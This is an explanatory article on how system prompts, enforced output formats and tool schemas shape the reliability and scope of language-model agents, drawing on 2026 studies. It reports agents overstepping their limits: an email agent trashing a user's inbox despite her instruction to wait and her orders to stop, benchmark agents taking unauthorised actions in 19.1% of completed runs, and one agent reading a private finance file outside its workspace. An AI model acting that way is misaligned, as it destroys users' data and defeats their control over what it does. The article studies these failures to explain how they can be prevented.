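# System prompts that fix tasks, formats and tools: how they affect the reliability and scope of language-model agents

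## What does a system prompt fix in an agent?

A language model is a program that continues text, and by itself it can do nothing else. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions, calls tools (such as a file editor, a web search or a mailbox) and reads the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and sort mail. The developer sets an agent's task, rules and manner of working in a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a coding agent's system prompt can be hundreds of lines long and that the agent does not show it to the user.

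System prompts are attractive because anyone who can write can change one without retraining the model. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) point to a United States executive order and a European Union code of practice that both treat such instructions as something a government can inspect and constrain. That approach assumes that the text reveals what the developer wants the system to do, and that the system will obey a constraint written into it. A developer's intentions are fairly easy to read from a prompt, but it is less clear that the system will follow them. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve.

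### An email assistant and its prompt

Take an assistant that goes through a user's inbox and suggests which messages to archive or delete. It must change nothing until the user agrees. A developer might write this system prompt for it:

> **Task.** Review the messages in the user's inbox and suggest which ones to archive or delete. Leave all other folders alone.
>
> **Output.** Return a JSON list with one entry per message, containing the fields message_id, suggestion ("archive", "delete" or "keep") and reason (one sentence).
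>
> **Tools.** Find messages with search_messages. Open one with read_message only if the sender and subject are not enough to decide. Use archive_message and delete_message to make changes the user has approved.
>
> **Prohibitions.** Do not archive, delete, move or label any message until the user has approved that change. Do not send mail.

The four parts are a task boundary, an output format, tool instructions and a list of prohibitions, and a breach of each looks different. A short program can check the output format by parsing the JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Judging the suggestions requires someone who knows what the user cares about. Careless tool use shows up as wasted calls or a suggestion based on too little evidence. A broken prohibition may not show in the answer, since the assistant can delete forty messages and still return a tidy list of suggestions.

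### One turn of the loop

Suppose the user now types, "Go through my inbox and tell me what can go." The harness, the software around the model, puts other text before this message and sends it all to the model together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the order for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A system message from OpenAI's server comes first, then the tool schemas, then the main instructions, which are either the ones that ship with Codex or the user's replacement for them. Next come a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any further developer instructions, the user's standing instructions, a description of the working directory, and finally the user's new message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The system role has the highest priority, followed by developer, user and assistant.

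A tool schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a weather tool with a required location and an optional unit, which must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The schema for delete_message would likewise require a message_id, but it would not record whether the user had agreed to the deletion. Anthropic's service combines the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into one larger system prompt, so the model receives the schema as additional text.

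The server then converts the whole list into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or parts of words. The rule against deleting, the definition of the delete tool and the user's offhand request are now all parts of one sequence.

The model continues the sequence. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a default setting in which each continuation may be a direct answer or a tool call, and the developer can make either more likely through the system prompt. The email assistant's first output will probably be a call to search_messages, with arguments such as "inbox" and a limit of 50. This call is a written request in a fixed form. The harness picks it out of the text, runs the search on the mail server, and appends both the request and the result to the sequence. It then sends the longer sequence back to the model, which may write a call to read_message, and so on. The turn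 ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the conversation every time. A rule can influence a step only if its text, or a summary of it, is in the input for that step. This becomes difficult in long jobs because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, many harnesses compact it by replacing the history with a shorter version.

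In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that manages mail and calendars, began clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta. She had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the instruction disappeared in the process. She typed several orders to stop from her phone, without effect, and had to run to the computer. She later called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

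Yue gave her instruction in the conversation, which compaction rewrites. Codex sends the main instructions in a separate field, and compaction replaces only the list of conversation items, so a rule in that field should remain intact. A system prompt can therefore keep a rule in the model's context, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Who else writes instructions

The developer's prompt is one of several texts that influence an agent, and their instructions may conflict. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule-following in coding agents, distinguishes six instruction surfaces, or places from which an agent receives instructions. The right-hand column below gives the email assistant's equivalent of each.

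| Surface | Who writes it | What it might hold for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harness default | The company behind the agent platform; users usually cannot edit it | General rules on calling tools and finishing a turn |
| System prompt | The developer of the application | The four-part text above |
| Tool description | The author of the tool | "Moves a message to the trash" |
| Skill description | The author of the skill, a reusable procedure for one kind of job | Steps for sorting newsletters |
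| Project file | The people who maintain a project | Senders whose mail must stay in the inbox |
| User instruction | The user | "Go through my inbox and tell me what can go" |

Project files come from software work, where a team keeps a text file such as AGENTS.md beside its code. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes AGENTS.md as project instructions for AI coding agents. An email assistant would more likely have a file of standing preferences, which would serve the same purpose.

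A developer who controls every word of the system prompt still controls only part of what the model reads. Other people may write the tool descriptions, and they and the developer mostly do not see one another's work. The person who wrote the mail tool may have added a line such as "use this to keep the inbox tidy", and the developer who wrote "do not delete" may never have read it. Neumann and colleagues note that in supply chains generally, an output can reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom can fully see the others' constraints.

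### A sentence and a lock

The prohibition in the example prompt works by changing what the model is likely to write. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the sequence so far, and the next token comes from that distribution. A line forbidding deletion should make a call to delete_message less probable. The call remains possible because the tool is still on the list, the model can still name it, and a harness with no other check will run it.

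Small probabilities add up in an assistant that runs every day. If the sentence reduces unwanted deletions to one run in a hundred, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted deletion in a year is about 97% (one minus 0.99 to the power 365).

Suppose we remove the sentence and change the mailbox connection instead. An application that connects to Gmail has to request specific permissions, and Google's documentation lists what each one allows. With the read-only permission, the application can view messages and settings. If the model calls delete_message, the mail server will refuse every time, even if the call is perfectly formed, and regardless of what else the model has written or what compaction has removed from the conversation. A limit like this, applied by software outside the model, is called enforcement.

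Restrictions enforced by software may block less than the agent's owner expects. Google's "modify" permission lets an application read, compose and send mail but does not allow immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. A developer could honestly describe this as access without permission to delete, but an assistant using it could still move the entire inbox to the trash. Yue's agent appears to have been doing this. In the screenshot accompanying Willison's post, one command includes a comment about trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Blocking permanent deletion would have left her mail recoverable but would not have stopped the run, whereas read-only access would have.

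Read-only access also stops the assistant from deleting anything even after the user has looked at its suggestions and replied "fine, delete those". The prompt permits changes once the user agrees, but a fixed mailbox permission stays the same whatever the user says. To enforce the prompt's rule, the harness has to hold each change until the user approves it, and permission systems of that sort have drawbacks of their own.

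Agent products usually combine written instructions with enforced limits, and the two are easy to confuse. Codex describes the agent's permissions in the prompt, but the blocking is done by a sandbox, a restricted environment around the agent's command-line tool. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. The sandbox would not cover a mail tool from such a server, for example. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or project file "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what the program allows. A rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

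Written instructions in the system prompt are still useful, because no mailbox permission can express "keep anything from my daughter's school" or specify which receipts are worth keeping. Most of what a user wants from an assistant has to be put into words. Enforcing a rule through permissions is most justified when software can easily recognise the forbidden action and the action is hard to undo.

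### Four meanings of "reliable"

People may mean different properties when they call an agent reliable, and a prompt can improve one of them without changing the others.

Valid output is the narrowest of these. The email assistant's answer is valid if the list parses, every entry has its three fields, and each suggestion is one of the permitted words. Developers can guarantee this with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format at each step. This guarantees only the form of the answer, so a valid list can still give bad advice, such as deleting a notice from the tax office.

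Task success means that the suggestions are good. An assistant can succeed at the task and still fail on format, for instance by giving sensible advice in a paragraph of prose, which the developer's program discards because it expects JSON.

Stability is how little an agent's behaviour changes between repeated runs, or when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each test task five times and scored consistency of outcome separately from success. An agent that fails a task all five times gets the full consistency score of 1, as does one that solves it every time, while an agent that solves it three times in five scores 0.04. An assistant that recommends "keep" for every message is therefore stable but useless, and one that is right on most days may still be too erratic to run unsupervised.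 Across 15 models released over about two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define as a mixture of consistency, robustness to changed conditions and accurate self-assessment.

An agent stays in scope when it takes only the actions that the user or developer has authorised, whether the limits are stated or implied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, open with a case much like the running example. A user asks for suggestions about her inbox, and the agent gives them but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional mail. She loses nothing of value, but the agent has still gone beyond her request, because being able to delete a message doesn't mean it has permission to. Their benchmark left unauthorised actions technically possible and scored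 completion and scope separately. Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and in 1,209 of those (19.1%) they also did something unauthorised.

An agent that fails its task can also exceed its scope, unless it fails by doing nothing. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent, running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing.

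The four properties also require different evidence. A developer can check validity, and often success, from the final answer. Checking stability requires repeated runs of the same task. Checking scope requires reading the trajectory, the full record of a run with its tool calls and their results. In the inbox case, the final list of suggestions could be the same whether or not the assistant had deleted anything while compiling it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring agents over the whole trajectory because reliability depends on how they act throughout a task.

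## Does a required output format make answers worse?

A developer who wants JSON can ask for it in the system prompt, which changes the model's input, or impose it through constrained decoding, in which the software running the model limits which tokens it can output. Many products do both, so when accuracy falls, it is hard to tell whether the prompt or the decoding is responsible.

To impose a format, the software turns the required schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are well formed. It then sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, which is called masking. Once the email assistant has opened the "suggestion" field, only tokens that begin "archive", "delete" or "keep" remain. The software scales up their probabilities to add up to one, then picks one of them as the next token.

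Constraining a model's output to a format takes some computing time, though less than it used to. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, expected JSON constraints to at least halve the speed of two 8-billion-parameter models, but on a current serving engine the constraints slowed generation by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27. The effect on accuracy is harder to determine.

### The losses that started the argument

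*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models' answers on reasoning and classification tasks when they wrote in ordinary prose, when the prompt asked for a particular format, and when they used "JSON mode", a provider setting that guarantees valid JSON. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% in prose, 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 29.9% in JSON mode. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, its scores under the same three conditions were 56.7%, 25.2% and 1.8%.

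The order of the fields explains that last figure. In JSON mode, every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the last-letter task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model writes from left to right, so it gave each answer before working it out. The email assistant's prompt in the previous section has the same flaw, since it lists "suggestion" before "reason", but swapping the two fields is an easy fix.

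On some classification tasks, requiring a format improved accuracy. When Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 possible diagnoses for a patient, its accuracy rose from 41.6% in prose to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suspect that the format narrowed the range of possible answers, while prose gave the model more opportunities to stray from the list.

The study has weaknesses. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the study's task descriptions told the model to pick from "four" choices and then listed seven. Some of the reported losses also have little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but 60% of its JSON replies on that task failed to parse. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema. Parsing failures can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's losses, though,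 because almost all of its replies parsed.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer service that enforces an exact schema. Compared with answering in prose, the model scored about three points lower on GSM8K and about three points higher on the last-letter task. So even in 2024, the size of the loss depended heavily on the model and on how the provider implemented the format.

### Separating the request from the constraint

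In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) make the most careful attempt to find the source of the loss. They tested ten models, six open-weight (anyone can download the parameters) and four available only through a company's service. The models solved competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that asked for a format, then with the same prompt and a grammar that enforced the format. The researchers counted a right answer even if its formatting was broken, so that they would not mistake parsing failures for reasoning failures.

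Averaged over the six open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking for a format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points but raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 56% to 92%.

Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format separately and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the prompt alone, and in the other three it appeared only when the grammar was active. Most of the loss remained when they added worked examples or the full grammar to the prompt.

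A request for JSON seems to make a model worse at maths partly because the model writes less. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free and structured answers to the same question, and the structured answer was shorter in 71% of them. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This pattern was nearly the same with and without the grammar, which suggests that the request itself leads the model to cut its working short.

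The averages do hide some large losses in accuracy. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model in the study, lost 11.9 points on competition maths when asked for JSON and 22.8 when the decoder enforced it. A developer using a small model can't assume that enforcing the format in the decoder will have little effect on accuracy.

Newer closed models mostly did not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5-nano, an older model, lost 5.2 points when the prompt asked for a format and 8.0 when a grammar was also applied. GPT-5.4-nano handled JSON grammars without trouble, but its maths accuracy fell by 59 points under an XML grammar because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues think its training in structured output covered JSON and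 did not carry over to XML. This is a small sample of four models from three companies, and the companies haven't said what they did differently.

Verma ran a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion about where accuracy is lost. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on 200 GSM8K problems, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON imposed |
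|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

In Verma's results, the request helped two of the three models, while the constraint lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points. Lee and colleagues provide broader evidence, with more models, harder problems and a test for each combination, so the request is probably the more common cause of worse answers. Verma's Llama result is still too large to dismiss.

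An experiment can also easily produce a format effect by accident. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B solved only 27.2% of the problems when answering freely, far below its usual score, because it reasoned at length and hit the output token limit before reaching an answer. A reader who didn't know this would have concluded that JSON makes models much better at maths.

The same Llama model did no worse when Verma imposed a schema on its tool calls. Those calls were already valid, so the mask had little to remove. This makes it hard to say that Llama simply performs badly with grammars, and it leaves open how masking alone can affect an answer.

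### What masking does by itself

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking can't hurt if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning all stay the same. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write its final answer. Let P(y) be the probability that it writes the exact string y with no constraint. At each position t along that string, let Z_t be the total probability the model gives to the tokens the grammar allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z_t, so over the whole string

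P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

if the grammar permits y, and zero if it doesn't. No Z_t can be greater than one, so neither can their product, and dividing by such a number never makes a probability smaller. If the correct answer is permitted, masking leaves it at least as likely as before.

For a one-token answer, a model might give probability 0.40 to the correct answer, 0.35 to other valid answers and 0.25 to invalid output. Masking removes the invalid output and leaves a total of 0.75, so the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53. A developer could get the same 0.53 without a mask by discarding invalid answers and asking again until a valid one arrived, which would take about a third more calls on average.

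With longer answers, the benefit depends on where the invalid strings diverge from the valid ones. If every invalid string begins with the same token as the wrong answers, the mask blocks nothing until the model has already produced that token, and then it turns a malformed answer into a well-formed wrong one. The probability of the correct answer stays at 0.40, and that of a wrong answer rises to 0.60. If the invalid strings begin like the correct answer instead, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.65. The proof guarantees only that this probability won't drop below 0.40.

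In all of these cases, eliminating the invalid output also removes a warning. Before masking, the developer's program would have detected that a quarter of the answers failed to parse. After masking, every answer parses, but in the one-token example 47% of them are wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on open models with matched prompts, and the models did at least as well with masking as without it. Some of the gains come from strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when it had to answer in JSON, but only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies had parsed. The scoring rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code fence, the markers that models often put around code. A developer whose program strips those markers would see a smaller improvement.

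A more useful gain came from constraining the answer's length as well as its format. On the last-letter task with four words, the answer must have exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when only JSON was enforced and 71.0% when four letters were also required. In one example, a model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the length fixed, the output was "oyaa".

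### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the reasoning is already written and that the constraint applies only to the text after it. In practice, many schemas constrain the reasoning too. A schema with only an answer field leaves the model nowhere to write out its reasoning, and one with a "reason" field makes the model write it inside a JSON string. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraining the reasoning may help or harm, depending on which lines of reasoning the constraint removes.

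A required format can severely lower scores. On the same last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field under constraint, and 71.0% when it reasoned in prose and the constraint applied only to the final answer.

This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues' findings. Asking for a format changes how the model works through the problem, so their free and structured answers differ in the reasoning as well as the final line. A required format can therefore lower accuracy even though masking a finished answer does not.

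The guarantee also doesn't hold when the schema excludes the right answer. Suppose the email assistant receives an encrypted message it can't read. The sensible response is "unsure", but its schema permits only "archive", "delete" and "keep". Say that without the schema, the model would have written "unsure" with probability 0.70, "keep" with 0.15, "archive" with 0.10 and "delete" with 0.05. After masking, "keep" has probability 0.50, "archive" 0.33 and "delete" 0.17. The assistant then recommends deleting a message it couldn't read one time in six, and the output looks the same as a considered suggestion. Similarly, a required argument in a tool call can lead a model to invent a value.

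The obvious fix is to add "unsure" to the permitted values or let a field be empty, but a weaker model may not use that option. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested restaurant-ordering agents with a schema that let them accept an order, mark it "needs_clarification", or reject it on safety grounds. With the schema enforced, gpt-oss-120b never accepted an order it should have stopped, but Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 14.3% of all cases. For example, when asked for a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu didn't offer, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted the order and listed pineapple as an extra.

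A schema can also permit the right answer only in a form the model is unlikely to produce. The formula tracks one exact string, but most correct answers can be written in several ways. If 0.30 of the correct answer's 0.40 in the earlier example came wrapped in a code fence, which the grammar forbids, only 0.10 of correct output would remain, against 0.35 of wrong output. The correct answer's probability would then fall to 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. The proof avoids this case by counting the fenced version as wrong from the start.

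A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows the effect of awkward wording. They asked models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, even though the scoring accepted the substitutes. Nguyen and colleagues see this as promising for filtering prohibited words, since the model still got most reviews right. The drop also gives schema designers a reason to pick field values that the model would have used anyway.

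### Valid and wrong

Enforcing a format helps when producing that format is the hard part of the task. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on 100 tasks that required JSON matching a given schema. Every model tested did best with a grammar built from the exact schema, second best with a general JSON grammar, and worst with no constraint.

Most current models can now produce valid JSON, but they still get some of the values wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the highest share of correct values was only 83.0% from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio.

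Constraining output with a grammar sometimes improves its structure but makes its contents slightly worse. *STAGE* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-4B when converting source text into JSON. The constraint raised schema validity from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference fell from 38.4% to 34.3%. Training the model on the task raised exact matches to 74.3% without a grammar.

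In Li's tests of ordering agents, all four models produced valid output every time once the schema was enforced, but the share of orders that were correct in every detail ranged from 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B to 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The scoring was strict, so leaving out a default drink size counted as a failure, but Gemma also accepted an order of satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Enforcing the schema made little difference to correctness. The change for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B could be due to chance, and enforcement reduced dangerous orders from the two smaller models without eliminating them.

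The most worrying results come from models small enough to run on a phone. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave short reasoning problems to three models with fewer than two billion parameters. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of the outputs were valid and 19.7% contained the right answer. When an enforced schema left room only for an answer, all the outputs were valid but only 11.0% were right.

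For a program that discards malformed output, those two set-ups are about equally useful. Many of the right answers in the first one came in broken JSON, so 12.0% of its outputs were both right and usable, against 11.0% with the schema. However, valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9% with the schema. A program can detect a malformed answer and ask again, but it will act on a wrong answer that is well formed.

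Ray then tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 requests to schedule a meeting, a task closer to an agent's work. The output was always valid, with or without enforcement. The model got 91.5% of the meetings right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. In one case the user wanted 30 minutes and the model booked 180. Of the 104 failures under the schema, 102 got only the duration wrong.

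By the formula above, this shouldn't happen. If the unconstrained output already fits the grammar, the mask has nothing to remove, so something else must have changed between the two conditions. It may have been the order of the fields. A validity check accepts JSON fields in any order, but constrained decoders often require the schema's order. Ray's request had the duration first, while the schema placed it after the date and the start time. This is a guess, since Ray did not isolate the cause, but it suggests comparing the two kinds of output field by field before enforcing a schema that the model already follows.

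A required format doesn't always make small models less accurate. SmolLM2, one of Ray's three models, became more accurate under the schema because so much of its unconstrained output had been malformed. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the drop isn't confined to the very smallest models.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If required formats reduce accuracy mainly by interfering with reasoning, the model should finish reasoning before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues tested this by splitting the task into two calls. The model first answered with no mention of a format, then rewrote its answer in the required one. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points.

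They also let models think in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured answer. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, with significant improvements in 43 combinations. This method was also riskier, since accuracy got significantly worse in 11. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and similar pieces in LaTeX, quality dropped even when they removed the markup before judging. Writing freely and converting to LaTeX afterwards recovered part of the loss, but thinking in a scratchpad first did not.

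Two calls use roughly twice as many tokens, which adds up for an agent that may make hundreds of calls in a turn. The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and from then on the decoder enforces the schema. This added 5 to 20 tokens to each answer. Llama 3 8B solved 48.9% of GSM8K problems when the schema was enforced throughout and 77.9% when it was enforced only after the trigger token.

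That was also higher than the 66.2% the model scored in plain prose, although the reasoning was identical word for word. The extra points came from extracting the answer more reliably. In the prose condition, the scoring program looked for a phrase such as "answer is" and missed correct answers the model introduced differently.

Accuracy can depend heavily on what triggers the format constraint. Nguyen and colleagues first used an opening brace as the trigger, since JSON objects start with one. But models sometimes write a brace while they are still reasoning, and the decoder then cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 30%. Applying the constraint only after the model produced its end-of-output token almost eliminated the problem.

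Developers who can't change the decoder can get part of the benefit by changing the schema. In a smaller test by Ray with four small models, 26.8% of answers were correct when the schema had only an answer field. Adding a field for a short rationale raised this to 36.5%. Letting the models reason freely and putting the answer into the schema afterward, as Ray recommends, raised it to 40.7%.

How far these results apply to agents is less certain. Almost all of the experiments score a single answer to a single question, while an agent alternates between thinking and calling tools, and each call has to fit a schema. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, because the schema there helps define a correct call. An agent that thinks before each call does some of its reasoning outside the format, but one that makes the call immediately is in much the same position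 as GPT-3.5 Turbo when it wrote its answer before its reason.

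## How do tool names, schemas and descriptions change what an agent does?

An agent's model chooses a tool based on its name, description and argument schema, plus anything the system prompt adds about when to use it. The model doesn't see the tool's code. If the email assistant has two deletion tools with names, descriptions and schemas that look alike, the model can't distinguish the one that moves mail to the trash from the one that destroys it.

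Often the agent's developer wrote none of the tool names, schemas or descriptions. Developers used to build their own connection to each service, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as fragmentation, with every framework and model provider inventing its own mechanism. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Anyone can publish an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools in the standard form, and any agent whose harness includes an MCP client can use those tools.

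### One call, from request to execution

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to find last month's invoice from the plumber, and the assistant reaches the mailbox through an MCP server. In the sequence diagrammed by Hasan et al. (2026), the client first requests the server's tool definitions. The server returns them, and the harness puts them into the model's input along with the user's message. The model then writes a call, perhaps to search_messages with the query "plumber invoice". The client passes the call to the server, which searches the mailbox and returns the results, and the agent's loop continues as usual.

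The model provider's service usually sets the format of tool calls, but a developer can also set it in the system prompt. The prompt in *ComplexMCP* (2026) requires the model to write each call as a JSON object between two markers, then lists every available tool with its description.

Long tool lists take up a lot of the context window. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) collected developer feedback in which users complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of them MCP instructions. A harness can instead show the model a short summary of each tool and load the full schema only when the model needs it. Wang tried this in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) with catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools. It saved about 4,000 tokens on average, and the models found the right tool about as often as before.

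### Which field decides the choice

Tools that do the same job can be presented to a model in quite different ways. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined records of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named send_email, with 78 different sets of arguments among them. To test whether such differences affect which tool a model picks, they gave five models a choice of two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools differed in one field at a time: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the argument schema. They used five tasks with 50 requests each and rotated the order of the tools so that position wouldn't distort the results.

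They modelled the probability that a model picks the tool in position i as

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that difference, and γᵢ is the effect of the position. When position favours neither of two tools, the odds of the model picking the tool with the first version are e^β to one. Among the statistically clear effects, the median β was 3.82 for the argument schema and 1.48 for the server's name, or odds of about 46 to one and 4 to one. The tool's own name had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates.

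Renaming a single argument almost stopped models from choosing a tool. When Li and colleagues changed an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id", five models chose the renamed tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was renamed "receiver", they chose it in 35% to 51%. The name "recipient_id" suggests an account number, but the requests gave email addresses. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same written description of the field.

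When two tools for placing an order differed only in the tool's or server's name, all five models picked the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. A difference in function could override this preference for the first tool. When the request asked for a copy to a third person and only one tool had a "cc" field, every model chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also had a field named "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, so an awkward field name sometimes meant that the user didn't get the copy they had asked for.

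Li and colleagues never executed the calls, and they ran these models with thinking off or at its lowest setting, so an agent that deliberates first may choose differently. The result still matters to a developer who connects two mail servers when only one keeps deleted messages recoverable, because the agent's choice between them could depend on a field name or the order of a list. The developer can avoid this problem by connecting only the intended server.

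### Better descriptions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, used a language model to check the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers against their code. They counted 7,894 cases in which a tool name was repeated, 3,449 in which the description gave an argument the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it didn't explain what the tool returns, and 773 in which it left out side effects, the information an agent most needs before it changes anything. Repeated names were the most common defect but may be one of the less harmful, because tool names mattered little in the experiments by Li and colleagues, although those compared only tools that did the same thing.

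To measure how a good description affects tool selection, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers, with all the servers in a group doing the same job. They rewrote one server's description in each group and left the rest unchanged. Over 1,000 requests, the model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. The rate was highest for vague requests, at 78%, and fell to 68% for detailed ones. In a separate test, a clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect on selection, while brevity had very little.

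These experiments tested only gpt-4o-mini, which is now old, and the 20% is the rate expected by chance, not the rate at which the model chose the same server before the rewrite. Being chosen more often also doesn't mean that the user's task goes better. *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026) cites a study by Hasan et al. of 856 tools on 103 servers, in which rewriting the descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points. The rewrites also increased the number of steps by 67% and made results worse in about one case in six. A developer who rewrites a description should therefore test whole tasks with the new text, since the extra steps alone could cancel out the benefit.

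Server authors also have a reason to write descriptions that attract calls, whether or not their tool is the best one for the job. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models used it when it competed with alternatives. Models rely entirely on this text, so they treat exaggerated claims much like accurate ones.

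Developers can use the system prompt to tell an agent which tool to use, but the agent may not comply. In one condition of *CodeCompass* (2026), the prompt told a coding agent to call a particular tool, which maps how the parts of a program depend on each other, before it edited any file. In 51 of 88 trials, the agent never called it. The average score was 99.5% when the agent used the tool and 80.2% when it didn't, but the agent chose when to use it, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. In 30 trials with the kind of dependencies the tool was built to find, no agent used it. Changing the layout of the prompt helped on some tasks but not on those. Similarly, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that agents used the attached MCP tools exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs.

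### Schemas going in, plain language coming out

After choosing a tool, the model has to write the call in a form that software can run. The results of two studies of this step appear to conflict on whether formal schemas help.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, described the same tools to the model in prose, in JSON Schema, and in JSON Schema with detailed error messages whenever a call broke the rules. All three versions contained the same information and required the model to write formal calls. The agent had to diagnose software faults within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

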